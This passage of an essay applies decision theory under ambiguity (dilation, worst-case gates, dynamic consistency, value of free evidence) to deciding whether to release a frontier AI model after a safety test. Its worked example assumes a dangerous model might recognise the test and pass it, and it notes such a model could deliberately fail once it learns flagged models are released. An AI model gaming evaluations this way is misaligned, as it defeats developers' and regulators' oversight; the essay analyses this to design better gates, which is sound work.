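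Someone who thinks the two meanings are equally likely should guess 75. That is also the best plan under the worst-case rule before a symbol appears. After seeing a symbol, though, the best choice under that rule is to hedge between the two possible intervals, which moves the guess towards the threshold. With the threshold at 96, the best guess is about 84.

Kellner and colleagues focused on the 48% of participants who reliably updated correctly on simpler problems. Among those who also disliked unknown odds and faced the unknown urn, a threshold one point higher raised the guess by 0.13 points, after allowing for a general tendency to move towards any number on the screen. The theory predicts 0.35 to 0.42. Participants who were neutral about unknown odds showed no significant effect. But the evidence that the unknown urn caused the shift is weak, because similar participants who knew the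 urn was half and half shifted their guesses by 0.10 points, which is close to 0.13 though not statistically significant.

To reconcile the two experiments, Kellner and colleagues suggest that people may ignore only messages that have no value to them in advance. The messages in their own experiment always included useful information about whether the number was above 50, while Shishkin and Ortoleva's included no such information. A safety test seems to fall between these cases, since a clean result is reassuring on reading A and slightly bad news on reading B.

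Epstein and Halevy (2023) ran a related experiment in Toronto in 2018, described in *Hard-to-Interpret Signals*. The signals were always informative, but participants did not know how informative. According to Shishkin and Ortoleva, this led people to depart further from Bayes' rule. The experiment tests ambiguous information more than dilation, because uncertainty about a signal's strength can't dilate an estimate when the signal's direction is known. The developer in the worked example knows neither the strength nor the direction.

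A more recent experiment also failed to find dilation. Wada and Kato (2024), in *An Experiment for Dilation Property in Ambiguity*, asked 66 students in Japan to value a bet on an urn of unknown mixture, and then to value it again supposing that someone had drawn a ball, shown its colour and put it back. Their model predicts that people who dislike unknown odds will lower their valuation, but they found the opposite relationship. The reversal means little, because the first valuation enters both of the quantities they compare, with opposite signs, so random error in it would produce a negative relationship on its own. In a second experiment with real draws, valuations again did not fall as predicted, but more participants reported feeling confused after two draws than after one.

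People seem to notice the problem when they can avoid it. In *A Test of Information Aversion*, Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020) found that 62% of participants gave up an extra €0.50 so they could bet without first learning the colour of the ball.

### A clean result in front of an expert panel

These participants were students who worked alone and bet small sums on balls and numbers. None of them estimated a rare risk, and in the betting experiments nobody asked them for a range. When a panel estimates the risk from a frontier model, its range can dilate for a reason unrelated to how individuals feel about unknown odds.

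The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a group of people who each hold a definite opinion about White's hidden claim. They all start with a probability of 1/2 for heads and update correctly, but end up with different probabilities. Suppose likewise that one panellist accepts reading A, another accepts reading B, and both say 1% before the test. After a clean result, one says 0.63% and the other 1.25%. Neither has made a mistake or become less sure. A chair who still reported 1% would be giving a figure that no one on the panel now holds.

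The experiments are more relevant to a panel whose members are each unsure whether the model recognised the test. Shishkin and Ortoleva's result suggests that many of them might leave their figure at 1%, either because they judge the test uninformative or because they have set aside a result they can't interpret. A reader couldn't tell which from the figure alone.

The chair can use Levi's question to tell these cases apart. Before the test, they can ask each panellist how likely danger would be after a clean result and after a flag. Answering 1% both times implies that dangerous models pass 80% of the time, and the chair can ask what evidence supports that. If the panel has none, the estimate to use at the gate after a clean result is 0.63%–1.25%.

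## Why a worst-case gate reverses its plan, and the remedies

A developer who accepts the wider range and keeps its gate can still make a plan before it sees the result. It can release or hold after a clean result, and release or hold after a flag, which gives four plans. Take the plan to release the model only if it tests clean. Safe models that test clean make up 79.2% of all models, and releasing one is worth 1.2. If dangerous models test clean at a rate *c*, those that pass make up 1% × *c* of all models, and releasing one is worth −98.8. The plan is therefore worth

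0.792 × 1.2 − 0.01*c* × 98.8 = 0.950 − 0.988*c*.

The same arithmetic gives the other plans:

| Plan | Reading A | Reading B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release whatever the test shows | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Release only if clean | 0.46 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Release only if flagged | −0.26 | 0.24 | −0.26 |
| Hold whatever the test shows | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the worst-case rule, the best plan is to release whatever the test shows. That plan is worth 0.20 under every probability distribution in the set, because it doesn't depend on the result and every distribution puts the probability of danger at 1%.

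After the test, release is worth −0.05 at worst if the result is clean and −1.26 at worst if it is a flag. Holding is worth 0, so the gate blocks release either way. Under every member of the set, holding is worth 0.20 less than the plan the developer chose before the test. Economists call it dynamic inconsistency when a decision-maker judges a plan best before a result and rejects it after every possible result.

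Inconsistency can cost the developer money. Suppose it has to pay 0.1 in advance for a launch, and does so because it values the launch at 0.2. After either test result, it would pay another 0.04 to cancel, since it now values release at −0.05 or less. It has spent 0.14 without releasing anything, though it could have held from the start for free.

### Why the plan and the gate disagree

In every 100,000 models, 500 are dangerous ones that the test could either clear or flag. The gate uses reading B after a clean result and reading A after a flag, so it counts these 500 against release both times. Before the test it counts them only once, because each reading places them in either the cleared group or the flagged group.

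On each reading, release produces a loss after one result and a gain after the other. On reading B, release is worth −0.05 after a clean result and 1.20 after a flag, which average 0.20 when weighted by the chance of each result. On reading A, the values are 0.57 and −1.26, which also average 0.20. The gate is applied to one result at a time, so it includes the loss but not the gain that would have followed the other result.

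A single probability assignment can't produce a reversal, because the value of release before the test is a weighted average of its values after the two results. If release is worth less than 0 after both results, it must also be worth less than 0 beforehand. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, connects the absence of reversals to the statistician Leonard Savage's principle that the ranking of two options should not depend on outcomes they share. People who make the two common choices with the urn of red, blue and yellow marbles violate that principle, and so does the worst-case rule. Siniscalchi therefore regards reversals as normal for such rules.

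With prior-by-prior updating and a fixed value for holding, a worst-case gate can turn a planned release into a certain refusal, but not a planned refusal into a certain release. If release is worth more than 0 in the worst case after every result, then it was worth more than 0 before the test under every prior in the set.

The size of the conflict depends on the highest rate at which dangerous models could test clean. Up to about 76%, the best plan is to release only if the result is clean, and the gate does that. Between 76% and 96%, the best plan is to release regardless of the result, but the gate blocks flagged models. Above 96%, the gate blocks everything.

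Economists and philosophers have proposed several remedies. The next table applies four of them to the worked example and evaluates each outcome using the developer's original set.

| Remedy | Estimate before the test | What the developer does | Worst case | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the set until it is rectangular | 0.50%–1.49% | Holds from the start | 0 | The 1% estimate |
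| Plan around later choices | 1% | Releases untested if it may, otherwise holds | 0.20 or 0 | The best plan, if the test is compulsory |
| Commit to the original plan | 1% | Releases after either result | 0.20 | Any response to the test |
| Keep only members that support the plan | 1% | Releases after either result | 0.20 | Indifference to outcomes that did not occur |

### Enlarging the set

A set is rectangular if it contains every combination of its members' probabilities for the next result with its members' probabilities after each result. The developer's set is not rectangular because one member has a 2.46% probability of danger after a flag (reading A) and another has a 1.25% probability after a clean result (reading B), but no member has both.

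*Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) proves that a decision-maker who uses the worst-case rule at every stage, whatever the results so far, makes dynamically consistent choices if and only if their set of priors is rectangular and they update it prior by prior. This parallels the classic result for a single probability assignment, where consistency requires Bayes' rule.

The full theorem also assumes that every member gives every outcome a nonzero probability. Reading B fails this condition because it gives a flagged dangerous model zero probability, but changing its clean rate from 100% to 99.9% satisfies it and barely changes the figures.

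Rectangularity works because it lets the developer value a plan by reasoning backwards. The developer finds the worst case after each result, then averages these worst cases using the least favourable probabilities for the results. A rectangular set has a single member that combines those probabilities with the least favourable ones after each result, so this average is also the plan's worst case before testing. An option that is worse after every result is therefore also worse before testing.

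Every set has a smallest rectangular set that contains it. In the worked example, it combines any chance of a clean result between 79.7% and 80.2% with any figure from the updated range for each result. The extremes are

0.797 × 1.247% + 0.203 × 2.463% = 1.49% and 0.797 × 0.627% + 0.203 × 0% = 0.50%.

The estimate before the test widens from exactly 1% to 0.50%–1.49%, so the gate is shut from the start. The ranges after each result don't change, so the gate stays shut after either one. The new upper estimate corresponds to 1,494 dangerous models in 100,000, of which 994 test clean and 500 are flagged. The unsettled 500 are now counted in both groups. This is coherent only because the total exceeds the 1,000 that the evidence supports.

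Epstein and Schneider give an example in which consistency seems too demanding. Their urn, like the earlier one, holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, but now you know that between 15 and 45 are blue. Someone draws a ball and first tells you only whether it is green. Before you are told, under the worst-case rule you again prefer to bet on "blue or green", which has a probability of exactly 2/3, rather than "red or green", which could have a probability as low as 1/2.

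If the ball is not green, though, the lowest possible probability is 2/5 for red and 1/3 for blue, so you would prefer the bet on red. If it is green, the bets pay the same. The smallest rectangular set removes the conflict by lowering the worst case of "blue or green" from 2/3 to 4/9, which makes "red or green" the better bet from the start. But 60 of the 90 balls are blue or green, so you would be giving up the 2/3 even though you know it is correct.

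Epstein and Schneider think consistency is natural when people's knowledge comes one step at a time. Their example is a process that goes up or down each period with a probability known only to lie within a range. They expect trouble when people have sensible preferences about payoffs that the next piece of information won't settle. A release gate seems to be in this position, because a test doesn't settle whether the model is dangerous. The developer's best evidence also concerns the overall rate of danger, as with the 60 balls.

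They partly answer the objection that the enlarged set contradicts the evidence by distinguishing the probabilities someone considers possible from the set used to make decisions, which can also reflect reasoning about future choices. On this view, the developer can record 1% as its estimate and use 0.50%–1.49% at the gate. A regulator would then have to accept a gate based on a figure that is not anyone's estimate of the risk.

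### Enlargement as a precaution

Several economists have since defended the enlargement as caution. Ceron and Vergopoulos (2020), in *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors*, use an urn with 100 balls in four colours, with as many yellow balls as red and as many pink as blue. A bet that pays 1 on blue or yellow wins with probability 1/2. Someone then tells you whether the ball is from the red and blue group or the yellow and pink group. The bet now wins only on blue in the first case and only on yellow in the second, and in both cases its probability of winning could be anything from 0 to 1. A certain payment of 1/2 was as good as the bet before the announcement, and it is better afterwards, whichever group is announced.

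Ceron and Vergopoulos blame the first valuation. The bet seemed to have known odds only because the uncertainties in its two halves cancel out. Their enlarged set lets the halves vary separately, which gives the bet a worst case of 0 from the start. The developer's 1% is exact for a similar reason, since every dangerous model either tests clean or gets flagged, and the uncertainties about the two outcomes cancel out.

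Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, describe the enlargement as adding experts to a panel on which every member has a veto. Each new expert takes its probabilities for the test results from one existing member and its opinion after each result from others. The new panel must not endorse any comparison that the old one didn't, and it must rank bets on the test result alone as the old one did. The smallest rectangular set is the most cautious panel that meets these requirements.

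Suppose the original panel has two experts, one who accepts reading A and one who accepts reading B. Both put the danger at 1% and value release at 0.20. A new expert with a figure of 1.49% then vetoes a release that both had supported, although neither of them ever gave that figure, before or after a result.

Riedel, Tallon and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Dynamically Consistent Preferences Under Imprecise Probabilistic Information*, call adding such members "overselection". They show that, under two modest further conditions, only members of the smallest rectangular set containing the evidence can be added, and none are added if the evidence is already rectangular. After the test, the updated set contains only updates of the original evidence, so the additions disappear.

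The precaution makes sense for a developer that can't be sure of carrying out its plan. The 1% is a good guide to release only if the developer treats clean and flagged models alike. If it might release after one result and hold after the other, the cancellation fails, and it could end up with −0.04 or −0.26. But enlargement also blocks a developer that would carry out its plan, and the extra danger it adds depends on the test, so if the developer drops the test, the estimate returns to exactly 1% and the gate opens.

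Replacing the worst case with a milder rule doesn't remove the need for the set of probabilities, or the penalties on them, to fit the planned sequence of tests. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2026) shows that a similar condition applies much more widely. If someone prefers plans that do better in every state and makes choices that stay consistent over time, the value they give a plan in advance must equal the value found by reasoning backwards, whatever rule they use. If they also dislike unknown odds, their rule must belong to a family called variational preferences, which extends the worst-case rule by penalising less plausible probabilities rather than simply excluding them.

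### Planning around one's own later choices

In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz proposed that people who expect to change their minds should choose "the best plan among those that [s]he will actually follow", an approach called consistent planning. The planner works out what they would choose after each result, discards every plan that requires a different choice, and picks the remaining plan they now judge best.

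In the worked example, the developer predicts that its gate will block release whether the test result is clean or flagged. If the test is compulsory, the only plan it will carry out is to hold the model whatever the result, which is worth 0. If it may release before testing, it releases the model untested, because that is worth 0.20.

Siniscalchi uses an urn to show that a planner may also settle for a compromise. The urn holds 30 amber balls and 60 that are blue or green in any proportion. One ball is drawn, and you win 1 if it is green. If it isn't, you learn this and can then bet 1 on amber or on blue. The best advance plan is to bet on blue, which wins with an overall chance of exactly 2/3. But you know you will prefer amber once you learn the ball isn't green, and planning on amber could leave you with a chance of only 1/3. A consistent planner therefore gives up the choice and accepts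 a fixed contract that pays 1 if the ball is green and 1/2 if it isn't, which is worth at least 1/2.

Economists had mostly described consistent planning as a game between a person's present and future selves. Siniscalchi shows that a person's present preferences between decision problems are enough to identify consistent planning. Someone who prefers blue now but expects to choose amber later attaches no value to having blue available alongside amber, but would prefer a version of the problem in which blue is the only bet. Similarly, the developer in the worked example would prefer an agreement that removes its power to hold the model after testing. To an outside observer, it would look the same as a developer that wants to avoid the gate.

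Consistent planning doesn't change the developer's beliefs or updating rule. The developer can also calculate what a written gate will do after each result, whereas a person planning this way has to guess their own future mood. But the developer gives up 0.20 whenever it has to test, and knows this when it makes the plan.

### Committing to the original plan

If the developer judged before the test that release was best whatever the result, it could bind itself by contract to that plan or resolve to follow it. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended the use of resolve, in which earlier choices shape later ones.

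Committing to the plan secures the full 0.20, but it also means releasing a flagged model whose probability of danger could be 2.46%, about twice the limit. The safety test would then have no effect on the developer's decision.

A developer that commits to a plan in advance may still use the test result. If dangerous models could test clean at most 70% of the time, the best plan would be to release only if the result is clean, which is worth at least 0.26, and a committed developer would hold a flagged model. Once the highest clean rate passes 76%, the worst-case rule selects releasing whatever the test shows, which makes the test pointless. At 90%, that plan is worth 0.20 on every member, while releasing only if clean is worth between 0.06 and 0.46. Many safety teams would prefer to hold the flagged models, which would lower the worst-case value by only 0.14.

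Commitment also has to be enforced. Epstein and Schneider designed their theory for settings where full commitment is impossible, and AI developers have rewritten their published commitments. A regulator would find it especially hard to enforce a promise to release a model that has just failed a test.

A plan is also limited by the list of results it covers. Riedel and colleagues report a proposal that consistency should apply only to contingencies the decision-maker had in mind when planning. Under this proposal, if the developer planned for "clean" and "flag" but the transcripts show the model tampering with the test, the developer can drop the plan without inconsistency because the plan didn't cover that result. A developer could misuse this exception by claiming that every unwelcome result was unforeseen, so the results the plan covers need to be on record.

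### Keeping the members that support the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, make the updating rule depend on the earlier plan. After a result, they find the members of the set of priors on which the planned choice is still at least as good as any alternative. They take the worst the planned choice does on any of these, keep every member of the full set on which it does at least that well, and update each by Bayes' rule. They prove that this keeps as many members as consistency allows.

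The developer planned to release, so the update keeps only the members that still support release after the result, meaning those whose updated probability of danger is at most 1.2%. A clean result removes the members under which dangerous models test clean more than 96% of the time, including reading B. A flag removes those under which dangerous models test clean less than 76% of the time, including reading A. The estimate becomes 0.63%–1.20% after a clean result and 0%–1.20% after a flag. The worst-case value of release is exactly 0 after either result, so the gate opens on a tie.

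The upper estimate is 1.20% in both cases because that is the limit. The developer's values have determined what it believes about the model. With the same evidence and the same clean result, a different limit gives a different range:

| Limit | Best plan before the test | Estimate after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | Hold | 0.63%–1.25% |
| 1.1% | Release | 0.63%–1.10% |
| 1.2% | Release | 0.63%–1.20% |

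With a limit of 0.9%, the plan is to hold. Holding is worth 0 on every member, so the rule keeps all of them. A developer that planned to release therefore reports a lower upper estimate than one that planned to hold. This is a serious problem for a gate, because a company can choose its plans to suit its interests.

Consistency alone doesn't determine the range. Hanany and Klibanoff show that many smaller sets would also satisfy it. The developer could keep only the member on which dangerous models test clean 80% of the time, and report 1% after either result. Or it could keep only reading A after a clean result and only reading B after a flag, which gives 0.63% and 0%, the same answers as the geometric rule.

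Hanany and Klibanoff accept that the updated set depends on the decision at hand, and prove that it must if the worst-case rule is to stay consistent after any result. They also prove that some stronger forms of consistency are impossible. For example, no rule of their general type can always preserve the ranking of every pair of available options, or always prevent a strict preference from becoming a tie. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) gives algorithms for calculating the updated set, so its dependence on the decision is not a practical obstacle.

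Under this rule, a decision can depend on outcomes that did not occur. Suppose the test has flagged the model, and two developers have the same evidence. The first had a contract that obliged it to release the model if it tested clean. For the first developer, planning to release after a flag as well had a worst-case value of 0.20, and planning to hold had a worst-case value of −0.04, so it releases. The second had a contract that obliged it to hold the model after a clean result. For the second developer, planning to release after a flag had a worst-case value of −0.26, and planning to hold had a worst-case value of 0, so it holds. The model and the payoffs are now the same for both developers, and they differ only in what they would have done after a clean result.

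The economist Mark Machina gave a rationale for this dependence, arguing that someone whose preferences don't treat each outcome separately should not start doing so halfway through a decision. Knox (2003), in *Foundations for Learning How to Invest when Returns are Uncertain*, argues that ignoring what might have happened is much less attractive with a set of probabilities than with a single one. He also finds that it conflicts with the basic assumption that the order of repeated observations doesn't matter. A developer that runs a test twice will usually think "clean, then flag" as likely as "flag, then clean". Enlarging the set to make it rectangular adds probability distributions under which one order is more likely than the other.

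A regulator who gates many similar models will see both test results, clean for some models and flagged for others. If the test works the same way for all of them, releasing every model is worth 0.20 on average whatever the true clean rate is, because any expected loss on the clean models is offset by gains on the flagged ones. This gives the regulator some reason to judge the policy as a whole. The argument is weaker for frontier models, which are few, differ from one another and can each cause great harm. People harmed by a dangerous flagged model get no protection from another company's safe one.

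### Whether the conflict discredits the worst-case rule

Each remedy has an awkward consequence, and some economists conclude that the rule itself is at fault. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that treating a dislike of unknown odds as rational leads to behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as refusing information and letting sunk costs affect a decision. Both occur in the worked example, where the consistent planner would rather release without testing, and the two developers with a flagged model act differently because of contracts that no longer matter.

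They also object to the rectangular solution. In a remark that Ceron and Vergopoulos quote, they criticize a theory of updating that applies only where it gives the desired result and gives no guidance when the information changes slightly. Enlarging the set partly answers this objection, because it can produce a rectangular set for any sequence of tests. But the resulting set depends on the sequence, so the estimate of danger changes with the testing schedule.

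Those who reply to this objection accept the behaviour but deny that it is absurd. Siniscalchi argues that turning down free information has a simple explanation, because the information changes what the planner will later do. Hanany and Klibanoff hold that the contract that applied to a clean result still matters, because it is part of what made the plan good. These replies explain why someone who already accepts the worst-case rule would act this way, but they give others little reason to accept it.

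Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, concedes that existing theories had not shown a dislike of unknown odds to be rational. He proposes that people facing unknown odds should aim for robust choices, which hold up across the probabilities they can't rule out. Whether a choice is robust depends on the alternatives and the context, so he thinks robust choices can legitimately violate the usual standards of consistency. This fits a release gate fairly well. "Release whatever the test shows" is robust as a plan because it is worth 0.20 whichever reading is right, while "release this flagged model" is not, because it is worth 1.20 on one reading and −1.26 on the other. The developer can endorse both judgements without confusion, but it still has to decide which one the gate should follow.

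Going back to a single probability would end the conflict, but the weights on the two readings would still decide which models pass. A developer that gives reading A a weight above 48% releases models that test clean and holds flagged ones, as most people would expect of a safety test. With a weight between 8% and 48%, it releases every model. Below 8%, it holds the models that test clean and releases the flagged ones, because it is nearly sure that a dangerous model would have tested clean. Each of these policies is consistent, but a small change in the weight near 8% or 48% reverses the decision on a whole group of models.

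## Which evaluations to run, and in what order

A developer with a single probability would run the safety test whatever weight it gave the two readings, because the result can only improve its decision or leave it unchanged. But a developer with a set of probabilities and a worst-case gate would sometimes pay to avoid learning the result. This affects which tests the second developer has reason to run, and when.

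### Why free evidence can't hurt a single probability

In 1967, I. J. Good proved that someone with a single probability assignment never lowers the expected value of a decision by looking at evidence first, provided that getting the evidence changes neither the options nor the value of their outcomes.

*Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) uses two urns to show how free evidence can help. Urn X holds ten black marbles and urn Y holds ten white ones. A fair coin picks the urn, and someone draws a marble from it. You can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Without more information, the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. If you can first learn which urn the coin picked, you will take the bet for X and decline it for Y, which is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5.

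The worked example shows why this always holds. Each entry for releasing or holding in the next table is the probability of a result, on reading A, multiplied by the expected value of that option after that result.

| | Clean result | Flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.46 | −0.26 | 0.20 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better of the two | 0.46 | 0 | 0.46 |

A developer that decides without the test has to choose one option for both columns, so it can get at most 0.20. A developer that sees the result can take the better entry in each column and get 0.46. This can't be less than the best single row, because choosing the same option in both columns is still allowed. If *f*(*j*, *k*) is the entry for option *j* and result *k*, then

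Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*).

The average of the maxima is at least the maximum of the averages. On reading B, the test raises the value from 0.20 to 0.24. When the same option is better after either result, the test leaves the value unchanged.

The theorem is about expected value before the result arrives, so a particular result can still be bad news. If you learn that the coin picked urn Y, your prospects fall from 1 to 0. The theorem also requires that getting the evidence has no downside. Bradley and Steele mention someone who learns the murderer's name before reading the detective novel, which spoils the reading. A safety test that delays a launch also fails this condition.

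Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Good's argument also assumes you are certain you will update by Bayes' rule. If you are unsure of this, rationality can require you to turn down free and relevant information. A safety team that expects pressure to explain away a flag has some reason to doubt that it will update this way.

### How the theorem fails for sets

Bradley and Steele then change the urns. Each still holds ten marbles, and there are ten black and ten white ones in total, but nobody knows how they are divided. Before you learn which urn the coin picked, black has a probability of exactly 1/2 and the bet is worth 1. Afterwards, whichever urn it is, the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. Someone who uses the worst-case rule will now decline it. They can foresee this, so learning about the urn is worth 0 to them and not learning is worth 1. They would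 pay any amount below 1 to stay ignorant. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld had described a similar decision in 2008, in a paper called *Is Ignorance Bliss?*

The developer in the worked example is in the same position, because testing would lead its gate to block a release that the developer values at 0.20. It would therefore give up as much as 0.20 to avoid a free test. The test's quality has little to do with this, and lowering its false-alarm rate would not help much as long as dangerous models might pass every time.

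The result seems paradoxical because Good's theorem applies to every member of the set. Suppose a panel has one expert who accepts reading A and another who accepts reading B. Each expects to gain from testing if they control the decision afterwards. The first would release clean models and hold flagged ones, and the second would do the reverse. But the panel controls the decision, and under the worst-case rule either expert's pessimism is enough to block release. Knowing this, both experts would rather skip the test. Bradley and Steele make the same point with a committee of two, whose members disagree about which urn holds the black marbles.

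The loss can be much larger than in the worked example. Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2004), consider someone who knows how likely an event is but nothing about how it relates to an observation. Suppose you have to guess whether a model is dangerous, and you know that 1% of models are. If you ignore the test, you guess "safe" and are wrong 1% of the time. If you use the result with no idea how it relates to danger, the probability of danger could be anything from 0 to 1. The most cautious strategy is then to toss a coin, which is wrong half the time.

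*Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) studies a version of this problem in medicine, where a clinician uses the worst-case rule to decide on treatment. It recommends identifying tests that cause dilation before anyone uses them. It proves that updating on either result of such a test never gives the clinician a higher value than ignoring the result, and under a mild further condition always gives a strictly lower one. Both values are worst cases over a set, so the proof does not show that patients do worse on average.

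### Whether a better rule would avoid this

Bradley and Steele describe the conflict as three claims that can't all be true: paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, sets of probabilities are a permissible way to hold beliefs, and every plausible decision rule for sets sometimes allows paying to avoid free evidence. They keep the last two and weaken the first. On their view, a good rule may permit someone to avoid free evidence but should never require it.

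The worst-case rule fails this standard, and they prefer the non-dominated-set rule, which excludes an option only if another option has a higher expected value on every member of the set. In the worked example, after either result, release has the higher expected value on some members and holding has it on others. The rule therefore permits both options, and the developer can't predict which it will choose.

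Bradley and Steele handle this by giving each member a list of possible values for testing, one for each combination of later choices. The list is −0.26, 0, 0.20 and 0.46 on reading A, and −0.04, 0, 0.20 and 0.24 on reading B. Skipping the test is worth 0.20 on both. The rule would require the developer to skip only if 0.20 were higher than every value on every member's list, but both lists include a higher value.

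They prove that this holds in general. The choices a member thinks best after each result are always permitted, because no other option beats them in that member's view. The member's list therefore includes the value of making those choices, which by Good's theorem is at least the value of not looking. The proof uses the same reasoning as the panel's disagreement, but without assuming that the pessimist will win.

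But the rule permits uncomfortable choices. In their urn case, it allows someone to pay anything below 1.5 to avoid the evidence, although the bet is worth only 1. By the same calculation, the developer could pay almost 0.46 to skip the test. Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule does better. Rules that rank every pair of options, as the worst-case rule does, have to violate independence, the principle that mixing each of two options with the same third option shouldn't change your preference between them. Violating it in this way can require someone to avoid evidence.

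For a release gate, the rule's larger drawback is that it doesn't settle the decision when members disagree. It would forbid release only if the lower estimate of danger were above the limit, so a developer could choose to release a flagged model with a range of 0%–2.46%.

### Whether the developer still respects the evidence

In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) looks for the value of evidence in people's beliefs instead of their choices. In his account, people value evidence if they defer to their better-informed selves. Someone with a set of probabilities finds a bet favourable if its expected value is positive on every probability in the set. Deferring means that, supposing your better-informed self finds a bet favourable, you do too.

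Molinari proves that anyone who updates prior by prior defers in this sense, as long as every prior in the set gives every outcome a nonzero probability. A bet that is favourable after each of several results is also favourable given that one of those results will occur, since its value is then an average of positive numbers. This kind of deference is compatible with dilation, whereas White's objection relied on a principle that your range today should match the range you expect to have tomorrow.

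The same idea gives the developer a safe way to use a test. It can plan to release the model but switch to holding it if, after the result, holding is better under every probability in its set. Molinari shows that people whose beliefs are sets of probabilities strictly prefer this to the original plan whenever the switch could happen. For example, if dangerous models tested clean at most 70% of the time, a flag would put the whole range of risk estimates above the limit, and the developer would hold the model.

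In the worked example, neither result makes every member favour holding, so the developer would always release and get 0.20. Under a worst-case gate, the developer would also hold the model when members disagree, and so forgo the 0.20. Molinari acknowledges that supporters of the worst-case rule may not accept this account of a favourable bet, but thinks there are independent reasons to reject their rule.

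Another explanation is that the inquiry is "unreflective", meaning that people revise their beliefs by a rule that violates a weak reflection principle. In such an inquiry, the usual norms for choosing at a single moment can make it irrational to gather free evidence. The proposed solution is to add a norm for choosing over time, without changing the beliefs.

Resolute choice is the best-known norm of that kind. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, argues that more evidence is always at least as good as less for people who are certain to follow whichever available plan looked best beforehand. More evidence adds plans without removing any, and extra plans can't hurt someone who will carry out the best one. For example, someone with a weather forecast that is right 90% of the time can imitate someone who follows a forecast that is right 80% of the time, by carrying an umbrella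 with probability 7/8 when the forecast is rain and 1/8 when it is not. They can also follow plans that the other person can't.

Ye's result covers most of the decision rules that people have proposed for sets of probabilities, and it leaves open whether rational people must be resolute. In the worked example, a resolute developer gets 0.20 with or without the test, so the test neither helps nor hurts it.

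*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) finds a related condition under which free information can have a negative value: the decision-maker uses the worst-case rule and has no available policy that ignores the information. A release gate deliberately removes such policies by requiring the developer to act on the latest estimate. A regulator who wants both a binding gate and a willing tester must therefore choose carefully which tests feed into the gate.

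### Settling how the test works first

The developer can do better than skipping the test if it learns how the test behaves before using it on the new model. A first round might establish whether reading A or B is right, for example by running the test on models the developer has deliberately made dangerous, or by measuring how well models recognise tests.

This round alone is worth nothing, because the probability of danger is still exactly 1% afterwards and the developer would release the model whatever the result. Its value comes from the next round, where the safety test now gives a single probability of danger after each result. If A is right, the developer releases the model if it tests clean (0.63%) and holds it if the test flags it (2.46%), which is worth 0.46. If B is right, it holds the model if it tests clean (1.25%) and releases it if the test flags it (0%), which is worth 0.24.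 A member that is unsure which reading is right puts the value somewhere between these two.

| Order of testing | What the developer does | Reading A | Reading B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | Releases | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Safety test only | Holds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading first, then safety test | Releases clean models on A, flagged ones on B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Safety test first, reading second, at a small cost | Holds and stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |

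The last row is surprising because the two rounds provide the same information in either order. After a clean result, the developer holds the model, which is worth 0. If it then learned which reading is right, it would release under A but still hold under B, so the worst case would remain 0. After a flag, the same is true with the readings swapped. A worst-case developer would therefore place no value on the second round once it had seen the first result, although before any testing it would have valued the two rounds together at 0.04.

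If the reading is settled first, the plan can't reverse. The set already contains every combination of a probability for A with the single probabilities that follow from each reading, so it is rectangular for this order of testing and needs no extra members.

The calculation assumes that one of the two readings is exactly right. If dangerous models could instead test clean at some rate in between, such as 80%, the first round would reveal that rate, and the developer would learn nothing from the safety test and release the model. The worst case would then be 0.20, the same as with no tests but still better than with the safety test alone.

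### Releasing only the models that fail

On reading B, the developer releases exactly the models that the safety test flags. The arithmetic is correct, because on that reading the test flags only safe models. But this policy would be very hard to defend to a regulator or the public, and it relies on assumptions that are stronger than they look.

If the test flags more than about 3.8% of dangerous models, a clean result leaves the estimate below the limit, and releasing every model is better than releasing only the flagged ones. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3.8%, the developer would need 78 independent runs on deliberately dangerous models without a single flag, and those models would have to behave like real dangerous ones.

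The 0% figure would also become worthless once the policy was known. Reading B holds because dangerous models expect a clean result to help them. A model that can recognise the test might also work out that the developer releases flagged models, and could then fail on purpose.

A more ordinary policy is to run the safety test only if the first round supports A, and otherwise to rely on the 1% estimate and release the model. This is worth 0.46 if A is right and 0.20 if B is right. It never does worse than not testing and does much better if A is right, but its worst case is the same. The improvement in the worst case from 0.20 to 0.24 comes entirely from the strange half of the other policy, and I would not want a gate to depend on that.

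The same arithmetic helps with choosing between tests. If dangerous models are known to pass a test 70% of the time, using that test improves the worst case, because releasing only models that pass is the best plan when that rate is below 76%. The test in the worked example might catch half of all dangerous models, but it might also catch none, so it is the worse choice under the worst-case rule.

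### How far a clean result can move the odds

Even when everyone agrees that a clean result is reassuring, it may be weak evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how weak for red-team evaluations, in which testers try to get a model to produce harmful output. The calculation compares two hypotheses about the share of prompts that succeed, an elevated rate *p* and an acceptable rate half as high. If *n* independent prompts produce no harmful output, the odds of the elevated rate are multiplied by

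[(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ.

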